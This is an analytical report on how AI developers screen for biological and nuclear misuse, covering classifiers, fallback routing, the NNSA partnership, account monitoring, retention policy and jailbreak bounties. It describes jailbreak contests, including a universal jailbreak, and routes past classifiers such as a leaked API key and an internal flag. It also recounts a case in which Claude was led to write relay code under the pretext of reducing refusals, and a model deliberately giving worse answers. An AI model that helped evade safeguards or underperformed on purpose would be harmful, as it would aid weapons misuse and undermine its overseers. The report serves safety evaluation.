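OpenAI also screens for biological misuse in two stages. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), as quoted by Anthropic, describes the first stage as a fast classifier that determines whether content is related to biology. A second classifier, which uses more compute, examines only the content that is. Anthropic's first stage instead looks for signs of harm or of a jailbreak.

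Recognising a question's subject is easier than recognising harm, because a question about a virus is still about a virus even if the user states an innocent purpose. A first-stage filter that flags topics should therefore miss fewer harmful biology requests than one that flags harm, unless the attacker has disguised the subject itself. But the second stage then has to examine harmless questions too, including every student's question about cell division. This is practical for a general chatbot, where most people ask about other things, but less so for a service whose customers are mostly biologists.

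With GPT-5.6, OpenAI also added classifiers that work from activations, though it describes them as a defence against cyberattacks, not biological misuse. For the later GPT-6 Astra, it improved how its safeguards handle context that spans several conversations, which a check of one exchange at a time can't take into account.

Other developers have published much less about their classifiers. In August 2025, Stein-Perlman judged that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published a reasonable outline of their classifiers and decent evidence that they worked. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think contained almost nothing about classifiers. It did not specify whether they blocked harmful answers or how well they did so. The later retest of Gemini 3.1 Pro by Marshall and colleagues showed a filter at work, but such a test can't reveal the filter's rules or what share of determined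 attacks it would stop.

SpaceXAI (then xAI) said in 2025 that it had deployed filters against biological and chemical weapons abuse, but didn't explain what the filters were or how well they worked. It also reported that even without them, its model answered 0% of harmful requests normally and 1% under a jailbreak. Stein-Perlman doubted this because the model did not refuse direct questions about making a well-known nerve agent. As Stein-Perlman acknowledged, the company may have intended its safeguards to be narrow, but without published rules, outsiders can't tell a deliberate gap from a failure.

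### What happens after a flag

A classifier produces a score, and the developer has to decide what happens when the score is high. The simplest response is to block the exchange, as Anthropic's first version did. Blocking prevents an attacker from getting anything from the model, but every false positive leaves an honest user without an answer.

A developer can also warn the user and let the conversation continue. This suits borderline subjects in which a single answer does little damage. It makes little sense for detailed weapons questions, because a person who intends harm will ignore the warning. Any visible warning or block also helps an attacker work out what the classifier flags.

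Anthropic introduced fallback, a compromise between blocking and answering, with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. When a classifier flagged a request about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the system notified the user. Anthropic can also run Fable 5 in a mode that blocks flagged requests, and it used this mode for some of its own tests.

Fallback makes false positives less disruptive, since the user still gets an answer from a capable model. This allowed Anthropic to launch Fable 5 with a very broad classifier. Its earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of bioweapons questions, and the company was no longer certain that this was enough against well-resourced attackers. If refusal had been the only option, Anthropic would have had to turn away nearly everyone with a biology question or delay the release while it refined the classifier. More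 than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, but that average includes programmers and novelists, and a biologist would have encountered fallback constantly.

Two months later, Anthropic was able to narrow the classifier by revising the written rules used to train it. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, with comments from experts inside and outside the company. They produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful and dual-use content. Anthropic reports that the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests.

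The safety of a fallback depends on the model that receives the request. By August 2026, that model was Claude Opus 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that it scored 61 on a general index of AI ability, one point above Fable 5. Anthropic nevertheless considers Opus 5 less dangerous in biology and chemistry, and people who use it directly can ask about those subjects without triggering a fallback. A fallback would protect against very little if the receiving model caught up in biology, so Anthropic has to measure the gap in the two models' biological ability again whenever it changes either one.

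Developers can also keep the same model and change how it answers. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 gives deliberately worse answers to requests about building the most advanced AI systems. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, so that it can refuse more strictly, and across a wider range of dual-use subjects, when a user has been flagged as potentially high-risk. The flag also affects that user's later questions, including ones the model would answer for anyone else.

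## Safeguards against nuclear weapons assistance

Anthropic could write the rules for its biology classifier from open literature and ask biologists to comment on them. Safeguards for nuclear weapons are harder to build because much of the relevant knowledge is secret by law. A company cannot collect that knowledge, put it in a test, or reliably recognise it in a chatbot's answer. A government body therefore has to help define what is dangerous and measure whether the safeguard works.

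### What a company may not know

In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act makes information about designing nuclear weapons, or producing the material for them, secret unless the government has released it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because the government interprets the Act as making it secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person worked it out from public sources.

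*AI “Born Secret”?*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes how John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified the work and made it illegal to distribute. The courts have never settled how far this “born secret” doctrine reaches. In 1979 the government won an order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before an appeals court could rule.

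Language models make the question difficult again. If a model combined published physics into something close to a working design, its output might be secret by law even though the model was not trained on any secret information.

The same law also makes testing difficult. To grade an answer, a tester has to know the correct one, and a company's staff may not be allowed to know it. An official could disclose a secret just by confirming that a model's answer was right. The company could use only questions with public answers, but that would mostly measure how well the model repeats textbooks.

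### How Anthropic and the NNSA built a classifier

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the nuclear stockpile, has the nuclear weapons knowledge that AI companies lack. In April 2024, its staff began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, trying to draw out dangerous answers. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the tests took place in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believed they were the first use of a frontier model in one. The company's later account of the project doesn't include their results.

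After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, which are signs that distinguish a conversation about developing a weapon from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency prepared the list at a classification level that Anthropic's team was allowed to see. Anthropic's staff used the list to build a classifier, which the company announced on 21 August 2025. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes the classifier's purpose as distinguishing a scientist asking about reactors from a spy looking for weapons secrets.

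The NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on synthetic questions. The NNSA supplied example prompts, which Anthropic used to generate hundreds of test cases, some concerning and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the scores against the correct labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

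This let the two sides work together without exchanging secrets, but it also made the test easier. The same agency supplied both the warning signs and the examples behind the test questions, so a danger missing from the warning signs could easily be missing from the test too. Anthropic doesn't specify whether its final figures come from new questions or from ones it had already used to improve the classifier.

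### What the 96% means

In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the questions about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it labelled 96.2% of the questions correctly.

These figures are enough to work out roughly how many of the test questions were harmful. Because the classifier made no mistakes on harmless questions, all its errors were missed harmful ones. It missed 5.2% of the harmful questions, and those misses made up 3.8% of the whole test:

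share of harmful questions = 3.8% ÷ 5.2% ≈ 73%

If the test had 300 questions, about 220 were harmful and 80 harmless. The classifier flagged none of the harmless questions, which is encouraging, but a classifier that wrongly flags 3.7% of such questions would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of the 80.

Almost everyone who mentions nuclear weapons to a public chatbot has an innocent reason, so even a small false-positive rate can make most flags wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that users hold 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear subjects and 10 harmful ones, and that the classifier flags 1% of the harmless ones and 9 of the harmful ones. It would flag about 1,000 harmless conversations, and fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. The 96% figure comes from a test in which nearly three-quarters of the questions were harmful, so it is a poor guide to how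 often a flag would be correct in ordinary use.

### On real traffic

By the time of the announcement, Anthropic was already running the classifier on a percentage of Claude traffic as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. It soon produced false positives, which it had not done in the test. Events in the Middle East had led people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news.

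Anthropic corrected these errors with a later step called hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together. With that added context, the system correctly classified the conversations as harmless.

Anthropic describes the nuclear classifier as a tool for identifying misuse, without mentioning any blocked answers. If the classifier only flags conversations for later review, a user could read a dangerous answer before anyone acted on it. Reviewers can still catch a user who returns with more questions, but review offers less protection when a single answer gives the user all the help they need.

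Anthropic cites an accidental test as evidence that the classifier also catches harmful conversations. Members of its red team, unaware that the classifier was running, sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts during routine work, and the classifier flagged them. This was a fair blind test, but Anthropic does not report how many prompts the team sent or what share the classifier caught. The company also reports that the classifier performed well on real traffic, but gives no detection rate or false-positive rate.

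### A partnership that depends on politics

In early 2026 a dispute with the US government put the partnership in doubt. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, with six months to phase it out, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. In March, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quoted an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology.

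The classifier runs on Anthropic's side, so the order would not by itself have switched it off. But NNSA staff have to use Claude to test it, and only they can judge whether the indicators still cover what a newer model can do. Claude 3 Sonnet, the model they started with in 2024, is many generations old. A safeguard that relies on a single agency's secret knowledge can go out of date if that agency stops taking part.

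### The case against the classifier

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety. She calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon a magic trick and "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has none to protect. The AI Now Institute summarises her argument, which accompanied an article by Gault (2025), in *Anthropic Has a Plan*.

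This is a strong objection to any claim that the classifier has prevented a nuclear weapon. It also limits what the NNSA's red-teaming can prove. A model may reveal no secrets when experts question it because it has none to reveal, in which case the result would be little evidence of how well its safeguards work.

But the argument is weaker if someone can get far with public information, as Phillips did. A capable model can gather scattered publications, reconcile them and explain them to someone who would struggle to do this alone, and the result could be dangerous even if every source was public. The classifier also checks for signs that a user is trying to develop a weapon, which may be worth knowing even when the model's answers are useless to them.

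The Phillips case can also support the skeptics. If a student could produce a paper design in 1976, design knowledge was not the only obstacle, and a chatbot can't supply fissile material. This is the best reason to think that chatbots add little to the risk from individuals and small groups. The argument is weaker for a government that already has, or could build, the necessary industry, because help with many ordinary engineering problems might save its weapons programme time. But a government also has its own specialists and good reason not to send its questions to an American company's chatbot.

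Anthropic's published case for the classifier is based more on future models than on present ones. Anthropic argues that developers need to watch whether models can provide dangerous technical knowledge as they become more capable, and that nuclear conversations are rare but high-stakes. This is a reasonable argument for building an inexpensive monitor early, but it doesn't show that today's models provide much uplift.

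Outsiders also cannot check the test, because they cannot see the indicators or the questions. They must rely on Anthropic and the NNSA, which both helped build the classifier. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, has a group working on nuclear risk with outside specialists in nuclear security and disarmament. Its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page warns that publications on the subject could spread dangerous information or draw attention to it, and the Forum promises to release material only after careful review. Secrecy is justified here, but a second team with security clearance could still check the test independently by writing its own questions and publishing only the scores.

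Another objection is that these partnerships give private companies sensitive knowledge about nuclear weapons. The NNSA limited this risk by choosing which indicators to share and keeping other information classified. Yet even a list of indicators reveals what worries the government's experts. Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build classifiers with the NNSA. Each company that did so would need a similar list, so more people would have to keep this information safe.

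### Nuclear risk in company frameworks

Most companies' safety frameworks give nuclear weapons less attention than biological ones, and some thresholds leave them out entirely.

Anthropic's 2025 policy still covered nuclear weapons. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold particularly relevant to nuclear weapons, for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

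Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, currently sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons that don't cover nuclear weapons, and it doesn't explain why. A separate threshold, for AI that can automate the work of large research teams, lists weapons development as an example, but Anthropic currently tests that threshold only on AI research. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1 likewise has a section on chemical and biological tests but none on nuclear ones.

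This doesn't mean Anthropic has stopped assessing nuclear risk. California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models both cover nuclear weapons, and Anthropic addresses those rules in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework.

OpenAI made a similar change earlier. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked all four kinds of weapon in a single category. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI kept tracking biology and chemistry, with High and Critical levels that trigger safeguards. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its research categories, which it studies without setting such levels.

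Google DeepMind's single critical capability level still includes nuclear weapons, so its written policy treats nuclear risk most like biological risk. In practice, the level may rarely matter for nuclear weapons, because it concerns attackers with low to medium resources, who are the least likely to obtain fissile material. SpaceXAI's 2025 description of its filters mentioned only biological and chemical weapons.

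The same imbalance appears in the safeguards. In its February 2026 policy review, Anthropic described the ASL-3 deployment rules as primarily about chemical and biological weapons. It also noted that some other companies had built bioweapons classifiers similar to its own, but mentioned none for nuclear weapons.

Fissile material is hard to obtain, which is a good reason to prioritise safeguards against biological weapons, at least for novices. It is a weaker reason to drop the threshold on state programmes, because states are the only kind of attacker that might be able to obtain the material.

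### How little is known about jailbreaks

There is very little public evidence on how well safeguards resist jailbreaks aimed at nuclear questions. Anthropic's test of 10,000 jailbreak prompts, published in 2025, used only questions about chemical weapons, and the large 2026 refusal studies by Marshall, Quan and their colleagues covered only biology. The NNSA classifier's 94.8% detection rate was measured on synthetic questions, and Anthropic did not publish how often people who try to disguise their questions succeed.

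Some tests also merge nuclear questions with radiological ones, as the research organisation FAR.AI does in its comparison of companies, though the two threats are very different. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, so it needs no fissile material, and hospitals and industry use many radioactive sources. A model could refuse every question about nuclear weapons but answer many about radiological ones, or the reverse, and a combined score would not distinguish the two cases.

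## Monitoring accounts and acting on misuse

A classifier that flags nuclear conversations without blocking them is of little use unless someone follows up on the flags. Follow-up is also needed in biology, where much misuse looks harmless in a single exchange. Developers therefore store conversations, search them for patterns, link accounts that seem to belong to the same people, and decide whom to ban and whether to tell anyone else. This work can catch people the classifiers missed and reveal gaps in the rules.

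### From a flag to a ban

OpenAI uses both automated tools and human reviewers to find misuse, according to BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe*. Anthropic does too, but its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that by default, staff can't read business customers' stored conversations with its strongest models. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and a log that they can't alter records every access.

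If a conversation looks serious, investigators try to find out who is behind it and what other accounts they hold. Typical clues are shared internet connections and batches of randomly generated email addresses. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from September, describes a case outside biology in which investigators linked nine accounts to a team in Russia that was writing software for armed drones. Eight of the nine contained only ordinary freelance work, so a reviewer who opened just one of those would have found nothing wrong.

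The company can then ban the accounts, watch for attempts to open new ones, use the case to improve its classifiers, and warn other developers or the authorities. Banned users can appeal. Between July and December 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals and overturned about 1,700 bans, roughly 3% of the number of appeals. These figures cover every kind of violation, so they don't show how often the company wrongly bans a biologist. A low reversal rate could mean that the bans were accurate or that the reviews were cursory.

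### Why patterns matter

Some users deliberately spread their work over many sessions. Anthropic's threat report describes a group in Yemen that used Claude this way to develop missile guidance software, so that no single session revealed its purpose. In another case, a procurement manager in Moscow asked for help with price requests, tender documents and supplier searches. Each request was mundane, but together they described a scheme to get around European export controls. The individual questions in a biological project can look just as ordinary.

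Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a reviewer gains by combining signals. Let r be the number of times more common a signal is among users with harmful aims than among everyone else. If the signals are independent, then

odds of harmful aims = starting odds × r1 × r2 × r3

Suppose, for illustration, that one user in a million has harmful aims. Such users are 20 times as likely as others to ask an advanced question about a dangerous virus, 50 times as likely to have a link to a military laboratory and 50 times as likely to hide their location. The question alone raises the chance that a user has harmful aims to 1 in 50,000, which is too low to justify any action. All three signals together raise it to 1 in 20, which is a good reason to investigate, though the user is still probably innocent.

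The result depends on the assumptions. Scientists in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve have to hide their location to use Claude, whatever their aims. If a hidden location is only twice as common among users with harmful aims, the odds in the example fall to 1 in 500.

### Five research projects

The threat report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its biological section describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support a weapons programme. Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish evidence of this kind from its own platform. Anthropic withholds the names of the people, institutions and countries involved.

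The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered a virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. The classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the request, so a system that assessed each exchange separately would have taken no further action.

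Anthropic investigated anyway and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company offers no service. The platform disguised where its traffic came from, and its developers used resellers and fake accounts. They also built a way to send a competitor's model the questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed the affected AI companies and government authorities.

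A ban evidently causes a determined operator some delay and expense but doesn't keep them out. This operator regained access within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. Claude wrote much of the code that sent biology questions to more permissive models, because the operator had presented the task as a way to reduce excessive refusals. The platform's customers could still reach Claude, and the virus research continued, with Claude helping to edit the results.

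In the second case, also from May, a researcher planned experiments on bird flu over several weeks and thousands of messages. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block such content, so all of this work took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which belong to the company's weakest class of models. Anthropic estimates that Claude's help was mostly clerical.

The third case involved relatives of the smallpox virus. The apparent single user was a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The classifiers didn't block it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. Fable 5's flagged biology questions also go to Opus 5, so a Fable 5 user might have received the same help through fallback.

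The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins, which don't spread from person to person. Both researchers described largely medical goals and worked within state-backed programmes. Claude's classifier let most of the work through because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, not to stop specialists from studying new compounds. In the fifth case, the researcher told Claude to describe some substances vaguely in official progress reports.

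None of the five cases involved a Fable or Mythos model. This is limited evidence that those models' safeguards work, because in four of the cases Anthropic discovered the activity or banned the accounts in May, before it released Fable 5 in June.

### A judgement Anthropic could not make

Anthropic doesn't allege that any of these scientists meant harm. The research could have led to vaccines, treatments or better warning of natural outbreaks. Even a full record of a scientist's conversations may not reveal the purpose of the work, partly because the scientist may not know it. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

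Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told the New York Times that the company does not know whether the virus research in the first case "was meant to be weaponised". He was concerned that a military institution was doing the research at all. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Anthropic chose caution because missing a malicious project could have severe consequences.

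Anthropic banned the accounts in the last two cases because the users had got around its regional restrictions, so it did not have to decide whether the research was legitimate. If a scientist in a country that Anthropic serves did the same work, the company would have to make that decision or rely on checks of the scientist's identity and institution.

The published evidence shows that scientists with state or military links hid their use of Claude for dual-use research, but it doesn't establish that any of them were developing weapons. Two outside specialists who reviewed the report before publication drew stronger conclusions than Anthropic did. Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological programmes, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. He wants only trusted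 researchers to have access to models this capable in biology. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist and former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said the findings supported concerns that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of making dangerous pathogens.

Anthropic does not consider the cases evidence of an imminent threat. It searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential. Because the search started from a list of suspect institutions, it can't show how common such work is among Claude's other users, and it would miss individuals with no affiliation to them.

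John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University quoted in WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, objected that AI companies have to make value judgements for society without democratic oversight. Anthropic decides which governments' scientists count as a concern, and a banned researcher can appeal only to Anthropic.

### ChatGPT users who asked about poisons and weapons

A Wall Street Journal investigation published on 25 July 2026 found that, since the summer of 2025, hundreds of users around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. Some received step-by-step answers that, according to OpenAI employees, a high school biology student could follow. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) reports that specialists in biology and counterterrorism reviewed the exchanges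 and judged some answers "deadly accurate" and potentially usable in mass-casualty attacks.

According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, OpenAI rated GPT-5 as high-risk in biology in summer 2025. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, yet OpenAI lowered the model's risk rating that autumn. Executives also reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers.

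OpenAI suspended the accounts but didn't report the users to the authorities, which US law did not require. Some users may have been curious or testing the system, so the number who posed a real danger is unknown. But Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026) describes one user who obtained detailed instructions for making a poison and then expressed a wish to kill their parents. Experts disagree about whether such answers add a new danger or mainly save people the trouble of searching.

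A ban does little in such a case, because the user already has the answer and can open an account elsewhere. The user may also be a danger to particular people, and only the police or another authority could intervene. But a duty to report every alarming question would cause serious problems. Most of the people reported would be harmless, and students and novelists might stop asking about poisons. A stated intention to hurt someone would be a much better trigger for a report than the subject of the question.

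Child sexual abuse material has an established reporting channel, and Anthropic sent 5,005 pieces of content to the US clearing house for it in the second half of 2025. AI companies have no comparable legal duty to report weapons questions, so each sets its own policy. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill in Congress in May 2026 that would require AI companies to report evidence of dangerous threats. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would give developers of the most advanced models seven days to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents, including biological and nuclear ones. A duty to report model incidents might not cover threats made by users.

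### Eleven months without the filters

Monitoring also fails when traffic never reaches it. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed such a gap in its Risk Report, a periodic assessment of the dangers its models pose. Its blocking classifiers for biological weapons had not run on any traffic from its human-feedback platforms, where people converse with models and rate their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these classifiers, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

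The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* attributes the failure to a software flag meant only for internal use. The contractors' traffic carried this flag, which switched off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious exchanges, so reviewers had nothing to review. Outside vendors had vetted the workers, and many vendors' checks could not have stopped even a CB-1 attacker, the novice in Anthropic's threat model. Anthropic concedes that such a person could probably have got a job with one of them. Most of the workers could hold open-ended conversations with the models rather than only rate fixed answers.

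Anthropic went back to the raw transcripts and had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, or about nine per million exchanges. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them on the same platforms, and another 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with possible dual uses but no clearly concerning misuse.

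The company considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That seems reasonable, but it depends heavily on Sonnet 5's judgments, because staff read only 92 transcripts and would probably not have noticed a harmful conversation that the model had marked as safe.

Anthropic also corrected its previous Risk Report, published in February 2026 while the gap was still open. That report had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic now rates the risk its models posed at the time as "low" rather than "very low", and thinks it more likely that other undiscovered gaps exist.

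In April 2026, an outside tip alerted Anthropic that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a model directly. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, then one of the company's most capable models, without the blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route had been open for several weeks and the company's own monitoring had not flagged it.

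In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) considers hidden gaps the right thing to worry about. If someone reported beating the classifiers, Mowshowitz would think it quite possible that the person had bypassed them without a jailbreak. Testing jailbreaks through the normal route can't reveal another route on which the classifiers are off. To find one, a developer has to list every way of reaching its models and check that the safeguards run on each.

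### Privacy and the need for records

Anthropic could review the contractors' conversations only because it had kept them. Many businesses have had zero data retention contracts, under which the provider deletes their questions and the model's answers as soon as it has processed them. Banks, hospitals and law firms value this because their prompts can contain patients' records or privileged legal advice. A classifier can still screen each exchange as it happens, but no one can later compare it with others.

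The people who ran the platform in the first of Anthropic's five cases used a zero-retention service to hide what their customers were asking. After the bans, those customers continued to reach Claude through partners that also offered zero retention.

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping business customers' conversations with its Fable and Mythos models for at least 30 days. It already kept conversations from its consumer plans. Its reasons for the change were that some jailbreak attempts involve hundreds of requests, and that large operations such as espionage become visible only across many requests. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a safety investigation or a legal duty requires it to keep some. In its August Risk Report, as quoted in Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*, Anthropic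 acknowledged that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention".

On 19 August, OpenAI promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep offering zero retention for its most advanced models. It accepted that some serious risks may appear only across several interactions, while its existing checks under zero retention examined each interaction separately. Its proposed solution, Private Safety Processing, automatically looks for patterns across interactions, either on the customer's own infrastructure or in storage encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI would receive only a narrowly defined warning signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

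Anthropic announced a similar compromise in September in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. It designed the system with more than 100 customers, including large US banks. The customer can store the records in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software searches a rolling window of these records for stolen login details and for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop biological capabilities. It sends any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate, so no one at Anthropic has to read the conversations.

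This arrangement suits a bank well. If a thief steals its credentials or an employee misuses the model, the bank has strong reason to act on a warning, and its staff can tell better than Anthropic whether an odd request has an innocent explanation. The arrangement would work badly if the customer itself were responsible for the misuse. A company that secretly resold model access to military laboratories would receive the warning about its own conduct and could ignore it. The system's protection against biological misuse therefore depends on how carefully Anthropic chooses which customers may use it.

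The system was due to reach customers in phases from autumn 2026. Until it is ready, eligible businesses can use Fable models with zero data retention, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* extends this option to Fable 5.2, released in November. Real-time classifiers still screen this traffic, and Anthropic can withdraw the option if someone abuses it. But Anthropic has no stored conversations to search when these businesses use its strongest generally available model under this option, even though the September threat report calls retained data necessary for safe access to advanced biology.

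Anthropic offers the temporary option for a customer's internal business applications, which should exclude an open resale platform. But some products built on Claude may pass zero retention on to their own business customers, under terms agreed with Anthropic. Anthropic then has to rely on the product's maker to know who the users are.

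## What bug bounties and government testers found

Account monitoring works best against attackers who need many attempts, because each failure gives reviewers another chance to notice them. The number of attempts needed depends on the other safeguards, and developers measure it by having skilled people attack those safeguards. Some take part in bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and others work for government institutes, which usually get more access than the public. People can change their approach when something fails, unlike a fixed set of machine-written prompts.

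### Anthropic's first bounty

Anthropic's first bounty for its classifiers lasted two months, and the company published the results in February 2025. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes. Anthropic counted 183 of them as active, meaning they had sent at least 15 queries and triggered at least three blocks. Participants knew the general design of the system. They had to find one jailbreak that would make the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the jailbreak got the model to answer.

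As in Anthropic's test with machine-written prompts, a language model graded the answers by comparing them with those of a model without safeguards. Here an answer passed if it earned at least half the unprotected model's average score.

None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. Anthropic also applied a stricter threshold, which required about as much detail as the unprotected model gave. No report met it on more than five questions, and no participant met it on more than six, even with all their reports combined. More than 30 reports succeeded on one question and only four on another, so a different choice of questions could have changed the result considerably.

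Anthropic used a simple model to argue that partial success is worth much less than full success. Suppose that a process has ten steps, that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each, and that partial answers are useless. The chance of getting all ten is then

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%

The calculation treats the steps as independent and gives the attacker one try at each. Someone who can keep trying, or who already knows some of the steps, would be more likely to succeed.

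Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic usually quotes "over 3,000 hours", which reflects the low end of that range. The estimate relies partly on self-reported hours. Anthropic concluded that the most successful reports mainly exploited weaknesses in the grading, so some high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores suggested.

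Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total, but no one found a universal jailbreak. Two features of the test limit what this result proves. Participants attacked the prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary requests, too many for Anthropic to sell it. They were also paid for answers with half the full level of detail, so they had little reason to look for more detailed ones.

### The public challenge of February 2025

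From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could try to break a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet whose classifiers screened for chemical weapons. The challenge had eight questions, arranged as levels. Altogether, 13,960 people tried the system in more than 800,000 chats. Anthropic reported 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work, but those figures include only people who passed at least one level.

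Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. One of them, a two-person team, used a universal jailbreak. Another was the borderline case, whose jailbreak needed substantial reworking for some questions. The other two also got detailed answers to every question, but their methods were not general enough to count as universal under the contest's rules. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000, including $20,000 for the universal jailbreak. It began offering prizes two days into the contest.

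Anthropic argues that the contest was easier than a real attack. Entrants could have an automated grader check each answer, but someone trying to make a weapon would have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during the week, whereas in normal use it could have investigated people who kept triggering them and fixed weaknesses as they appeared. Both points are fair, but a real attacker would also have more than a week.

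The grader made mistakes too. It refused to assess about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimates that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions. The company regraded the submissions of the two people who had stopped one level short.

### The tests behind the January 2026 design

Anthropic paid participants to attack four successive designs before publishing its cheaper classifier system in January 2026. Each test used eight questions and kept the half-detail threshold for a passing answer. Anthropic also began classing any attack that passed on more than five of the eight questions as a "high-risk vulnerability", which let it compare designs even when nobody found a universal jailbreak.

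| Design | Model protected | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| Single exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 |
| Light classifier, then exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | None at full detail |
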